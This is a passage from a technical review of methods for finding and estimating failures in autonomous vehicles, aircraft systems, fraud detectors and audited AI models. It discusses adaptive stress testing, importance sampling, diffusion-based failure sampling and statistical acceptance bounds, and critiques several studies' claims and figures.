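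The benchmark also compared defences. Adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data, improved the neural network on all three datasets with validity rules. On the loan data, it raised the network's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Limiting extreme values before the detector saw them did not help reliably.

### Detectors that adapt in use

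A deployed detector can also change as new fraud arrives. FraudFox, the system at Amazon that Butler and colleagues describe, combines risk scores from several sources. Each time the company learns whether an order was fraudulent, FraudFox adjusts the weight of each source. It can discount old evidence, so a source that is no longer reliable loses influence sooner.

FraudFox gives more weight to orders near the boundary between passing and investigation, because fraudsters who probe the system tend to settle just below it. An order's weight is proportional to e^(−αD), where D is its distance from the boundary and α is a setting. If α is 1, an order at a distance of 2 has about 14% of the weight of one on the boundary. In the payment example, the $100 payments would get the most weight among the approved payments, because their score of 0.4 is closest to the threshold of 0.5.

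The published evidence for FraudFox is limited. One chart shows lower fraud losses after its introduction but gives no amounts. In an artificial test, a reliable score and a nearly useless one swapped roles at step 30. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it discounted old evidence, while a fixed combination of scores did not recover. The test shows that FraudFox can adapt to a single sudden change, but not whether it can adapt to a fraudster who keeps responding to each new version.

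FraudFox also can't learn from outcomes until they are known. A search with AST or a simulated fraudster can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, so a bank has reason to use one alongside FraudFox. Which search to use depends on what the bank wants to know.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AST with a model of honest customers | Which successful fraud is hardest to tell from normal use? |
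| AST with a model of past fraudsters | Which familiar behaviour still gets past the detector? |
| A gain-maximising agent, as in the Virginia study | How much can a fraudster take after learning how the detector responds? |
| FRAUD-RLA | How often can a fraudster with limited knowledge get single payments approved, and after how many attempts? |
| Adversarial risk analysis | What will an opponent with uncertain aims and beliefs probably do, and how should the detector allow for it? |

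## What the most likely failure leaves out

Even with a suitable disturbance model, AST gives a bank, carmaker or regulator limited information, because it searches for one failure path and most systems can fail in many ways.

### Many versions of one failure

AST often returns the same kind of failure. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) explain that the objective causes this, not any particular search algorithm. Paths close to the most likely failure are nearly as likely, so with enough training, all the best-scoring paths are minor variations of it.

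The repeated failure may also be one that the system could not have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues found both problems in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. Tree search returned 25 failures, all of the same kind. The leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. This counted as a failure because the tester's definition depended only on the distance between them.

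The researchers then added a reward for failures that differed from those already found. To compare two paths, their program divides each into n segments and finds the centre of each segment. The difference D is the average distance between matching centres:

D = (|c₁ − c₁′| + |c₂ − c₂′| + … + |cₙ − cₙ′|) / n

A new failure earns γ times its average difference from the best earlier ones, where γ is a setting. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

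| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference added |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks up to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the leading car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The two new kinds of failure are useful because they point to weaknesses in the driving program, but the pedestrian still caused most failures. The new reward also no longer ranks failures by likelihood alone. Each extra metre of difference offsets γ standard deviations of disturbance, so with a large γ, a strange failure can rank above a likely one.

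In a separate experiment, Corso, Du and colleagues changed the definition of failure to account for blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules in which the safe distance depends on the road users' speeds, response times and braking. Once the distance becomes unsafe, each road user must respond in a prescribed way, and anyone who does not is at fault. With the researchers' settings, a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 9 metres to stop for a pedestrian crossing ahead. A collision counted as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps.

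They trained one neural-network search agent with this new definition and another with the original, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the original definition, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new definition, the car broke the rules at some point in every recorded collision. The definition guarantees this, so the better evidence is that in most of these collisions the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one of them, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

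The printed reward has a sign that works against its purpose. If a run ends without a blameworthy collision, its penalty grows as the car breaks the rules more, although the researchers argue that more rule-breaking brings a run closer to failure. The rules also assign no fault until a collision is imminent. A car that approaches a busy kerb too fast is not at fault until it has lost the safe distance, so a lack of foresight can go unnoticed. The researchers left combining the two changes for later work.

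Varying the starting situation is another way to find different failures. Lipkis and Agogino trained a search agent on a simple landing simulation in which an aircraft starts slightly left or right of the runway's centreline. The agent learned to make the aircraft miss the runway on either side, depending on its position. From any one start, though, the agent still learns only the more likely failure.

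### One path and the total risk

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues claim that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures, because no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of any single failure path, but not the total probability of failure, which is the sum over all such paths. Even in the earlier three-step example, the most likely failure path had a probability of 0.01, while the total failure probability was 0.0523.

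A system whose most likely failure is less probable than another's can still fail more often overall. Suppose system A has a single failure path with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and system B has a million failure paths, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. A's most likely failure is 10,000 times as likely as B's, yet B fails in one run out of ten, 100 times as often as A.

Multiplying the highest path likelihood by the number of failure paths gives a valid upper bound on the total probability of failure. But a long simulation can have so many failure paths that the bound is useless.

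For continuous disturbances, the path likelihood is a density, so it does not bound a probability. The landing simulation shows how different the path likelihood and the failure probability can be. The aircraft's starting deviation has a standard deviation of 0.1, and at each of ten steps a gust moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 0.03. A failure is a landing more than 1 unit from the centreline. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so Lipkis and Agogino could calculate the failure probability exactly. It is about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, or one in 2.5 trillion.

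The density of the most likely failure path, including the starting deviation, is about 2.6. If the tester measured distances in hundredths of a unit, the density would be 2.6 × 10⁻²². Neither number measures how often the aircraft fails. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake a tiny density for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

### Importance sampling

Random simulation would need trillions of landings to estimate this failure probability. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because it draws disturbances from another distribution, q, under which failures are common. It then corrects for having made them common:

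estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is the disturbance path in run i, and p is its likelihood under the disturbance model. The function f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose a gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 always causes a failure, and the tester makes it happen in half the runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, which is correct.

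The method requires q to be able to produce every failure path that p can. Suppose an equally likely gust from the other side also causes a failure, but q never produces it. The true failure probability is then 0.0002, but the estimate stays at 0.0001, and the error can't be detected from the results.

The ideal q is the failure distribution. Every run would then fail and have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. The tester can't construct this distribution without knowing the failure probability, but AST searches for the distribution's highest point. Lipkis and Agogino therefore built q around what their search agent learned. At each step, the disturbance has a 5% chance of being drawn from the original disturbance model and a 95% chance of being drawn from a copy centred on the agent's choice. They continue each run to the full number of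 steps even after a failure, which removes the advantage AST gives short paths.

A tester who has several known failure paths should base each run on just one of them. If one path pushes the aircraft left and another pushes it right, switching between them at every step would leave it near the centre.

After 25,000 training runs, they drew 10 million runs from q. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19% below the true value. This is impressive for so rare a failure, but the standard deviation was 42% of the estimate, and reducing it to 10% would take about 18 times as many runs. Lipkis and Agogino overstate the uncertainty when they conclude that there is a nearly 50% chance that the failure probability is arbitrarily low. Their only basis is that an interval of three standard deviations includes zero, which does not imply this.

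Long paths make the problem worse because the weights of their steps multiply. Drawing 5% of disturbances from the original model limits each step's weight to 20, but the weight of a ten-step path can still reach 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. A few runs with huge weights can then determine the estimate.

Lipkis and Agogino report that an incompletely trained search agent consistently produced estimates that were too low. A weak search can therefore make a system look safer than it is, even when the formula is correct.

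### A map of the failures

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) builds a surrogate model of where the system fails and uses it to calculate the failure probability. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts what happens under untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

In each round, the program chooses three new tests: one where the surrogate is uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. An experiment with two separate failure regions and a known answer shows why it needs all three. Each version had 90 runs.

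| Where the program placed its tests | Runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure regions only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Uncertain areas only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The version of the search that found the most failures estimated the total risk about five times less accurately than the version that found the fewest. Finding many failures is therefore weak evidence that a search has measured the total risk well.

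Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways in images from a flight simulator. They varied the aircraft's distance from the runway and the angle of its approach. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but its estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, random simulation would have found about six failures in as many runs. The study can't confirm the estimate because the true failure probability is unknown, but the estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

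The method suits this problem because only two numbers vary. The program calculates the failure probability by evaluating the surrogate at 500 values of each, or 250,000 combinations. With six varying numbers, the same grid would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. AST's paths can involve hundreds of numbers, so this version of the method could not replace AST for a crosswalk or an aircraft encounter.

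### Sampling many failures

Another approach, which AST is not designed for, is to draw a representative sample of failures. If 70% of a car's failures involve late braking, about 70% of the sampled failures should too.

The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs, can also misrepresent the distribution of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the method's samples with failures from random simulation at a road intersection. In one scenario, the method missed two areas that contained many of the true failures. In another, it sampled a rare kind of failure far too often.

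A state-dependent distribution, which chooses disturbances according to the current situation, is more flexible. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, 2021) used one that was more efficient than ordinary importance sampling, though a very large number of possible situations may limit its use.

More recent work uses diffusion models, neural networks best known for generating images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained one to generate whole disturbance paths. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

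1. Run the system with random disturbances and record the robustness of each run, a score for how far it stayed from failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate disturbances for any requested robustness.
3. Request robustness scores between the current threshold and failure, and run the system with the results.
4. Lower the threshold so that only the most dangerous 30% or 50% of the new runs fall below it, retrain the model on dangerous runs, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

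The training procedure does not weight the runs by p/q, so the final sample is not guaranteed to match the failure distribution. Delecki and colleagues checked the match against random simulation. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, they needed 2 billion random runs and 520 days of sampling time. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs.

In tests on five systems, including an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 disturbance values per run, DiFS reportedly represented the failures better than AST or the cross-entropy method. The comparison with AST is a little unfair, since AST is not designed to represent all the failures.

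Warner and colleagues compared AST and DiFS on their commercial truck. The table shows the results after training.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST caused collisions far more often and with less computation, but they all followed a similar pattern. The DiFS collisions were more varied and much more likely, so AST had probably not found the most likely failure, even though it is designed to do so. Each collision's likelihood is totaled over only the steps before impact, so differences in the timing of the collisions could account for part of the gap.

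Warner and colleagues also asked which collisions the truck could have avoided. They called a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about the truck's limit. By this test, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable, and the planner was to blame for the other five. The test is simpler than the driving rules for the crosswalk. Nine collisions are too few to show how common avoidable and unavoidable collisions are.

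The 3.1% is not an estimate of how often the truck crashes, because DiFS is designed to generate dangerous disturbances. A sample of failures can show which kinds are more common than others, but estimating the overall probability of failure also requires the importance weights.

Diffusion models can be slow to generate samples because they remove noise in many small steps. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes models that take 1,000 steps and faster copies that take one. In three of four intersection scenarios, the copies represented the true failures about as well as the originals.

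### Searches that find nothing

When AST finds no failure, as in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, the result alone does not show whether the system is safe there or the search was too weak to find a failure.

Random simulation does bound the failure probability. The truck had no collisions in its 2,000 random runs, so its failure probability under that disturbance model is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. This is consistent with the collisions that AST and DiFS found.

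*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a statistical acceptance test for controllers whose vendor does not reveal how they work. A run fails if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. The Clopper–Pearson method then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from the number of failures. At 90% confidence, the bound is the failure probability at which a test would produce so few failures only 10% of the time.

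| Failures observed | Runs needed to show a failure probability of at most 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

These numbers are manageable because 5% is a lenient standard. Showing that the failure probability is at most one in a million would take about 2.3 million runs with no failures.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. It applies only to the simulator and kind of noise that the tester used. GS and colleagues tested a controller that steers a simulated robot to a goal. It failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, which met their 5% standard, but in 38.9% of runs with normally distributed sensor noise set at 5% of the sensor's range.

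One of their tests also appears to use a weak search. When they altered the same controller's sensor readings by up to 6% in a way meant to be adversarial, it failed in only 2.9% of runs, but it failed in 25.2% with uniform random noise at a setting of 5%. If the two scales are the same, a good adversary could have done at least as much damage by copying the random noise. The low failure rate under attack is therefore weak evidence that the controller is robust.

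*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing earlier results. Its method is intended for systems such as language models, where a person may have to check every answer. The auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs on which the system's accuracy falls below a target. Ordinary statistical tests can give false alarms if the auditor keeps checking the results and stops at a convenient moment. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm no matter when the auditor stops.

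The test works like a series of bets against the system. Suppose the target accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that the true figure for some subgroup is 63%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.76 (0.63/0.83) after each correct answer and by 2.18 (0.37/0.17) after each wrong one. If the system meets the target in every subgroup, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can declare a failure as soon as it does. If the true accuracy is 58%, this takes roughly 20 answers.

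Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language model that extracts information from clinical notes. The model's answers matched those of human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the category of each question.

The opposite conclusion, that the system has passed, is much weaker, because it means only that the auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing subgroup within a chosen number of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably reach this conclusion any sooner. In their simulations, weaker strategies often passed systems with a deliberate flaw. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists.

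The guarantee also covers only subgroups above a minimum size, which was 5% of all inputs in the experiments. Failures that occur once in a million encounters are far too rare to form such a subgroup, so the method can't show whether the 82 aircraft situations were safe.

A guided search can in principle support a bound if the tester knows q and weights the runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a limited number of runs. But bounds on weighted averages generally become loose when a few weights can be very large, as in the landing simulation.

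### Errors in the disturbance model

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST requires accurate models of everyone and everything in the simulation. An inaccurate model can change which failure AST ranks as most likely.

Many AST studies assume that sensor errors at different time steps are independent. Suppose a car fails after either a single error of two standard deviations or a steady error of one standard deviation over ten steps. If the errors are independent, the single error is about 20 times as likely. But real errors may persist, as when a sensor is slightly misaligned. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the steady error is about 90 million times as likely as the single one, and an engineer who assumed independence would repair the less likely fault first.

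The tester can include this persistence by adding the previous error to the simulation's state. Lipkis and Agogino warn that leaving even a small correlation out of the model can make a real failure impossible to find in practice.

Persistent errors also weaken the case for testing a truck with the largest position errors a safety requirement would allow, as Warner and colleagues did. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation of the error along the road was 2 metres. A sensor could stay within such a limit and still err in the same direction for several seconds, which independent errors would rarely reproduce.

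Estimates of total risk are just as sensitive to the assumed distribution. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees, its failure probability would be 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.75 degrees, it would be 2.3%, or 17 times as high. Moss and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to recorded flights. Recorded data are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the system, as fraudsters do.

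Sometimes a tester has no reasonable probability model. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. The search agent controls the eight nearest vehicles, each of which can change lanes in either direction, accelerate, brake or carry on. This gives 390,625 combinations at every step, and the drivers react to one another, so it is hard to estimate how likely each combination is.

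One study replaced the likelihood with human judgement. People labelled situations from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network learned to predict the labels. The search agent earned a reward for situations that this network rated dangerous. When the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The researchers judged the results with the formal driving rules that Corso, Du and colleagues had used to assign blame. In one of two highway scenarios, the median share of improper driving in a failure rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32% with human judgement. An alternative that used the tested network's estimates of which moments mattered most brought little improvement.

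This approach helps a tester find failures in which the system drove badly, but it gives up AST's distinctive aim of finding the most likely failures. The labels record how dangerous a situation looks, not how often it occurs, so the search doesn't favour ordinary traffic over a bizarre combination of manoeuvres.

### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can also be wrong about what happens after a disturbance. It may produce failures that would not occur in reality, as the simplified crosswalk simulators sometimes did, or leave out the conditions that cause real ones. A more detailed simulator helps with both problems, but only a comparison with the real system shows how many errors remain.

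Moss and colleagues propose such a comparison for the runway detector. A tester would fly a representative set of safe approaches and compare the detector's real output with its output in simulation. The team had not done this when they published the study. GS and colleagues also leave tests in a real deployment for later work.

If the tester flew only the approaches on which the simulated detector failed, the flights could reveal failures that occur only in simulation, but not real failures that the simulation missed. To find the missed failures, the tester must also fly approaches on which the simulated detector succeeded. If the detector found the runway on 45 of these approaches, chosen independently and at random, the tester could conclude with 90% confidence that it fails on at most 5% of them.

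A runway detector is relatively easy to check because a pilot can land the aircraft whether or not the detector works. A tester can't safely recreate a near mid-air collision or a truck crash, but could compare the parts of the failure that are safe to reproduce. For example, the tester could give the truck's software the same false positions on a closed track with no other vehicle present, and compare how the truck brakes.
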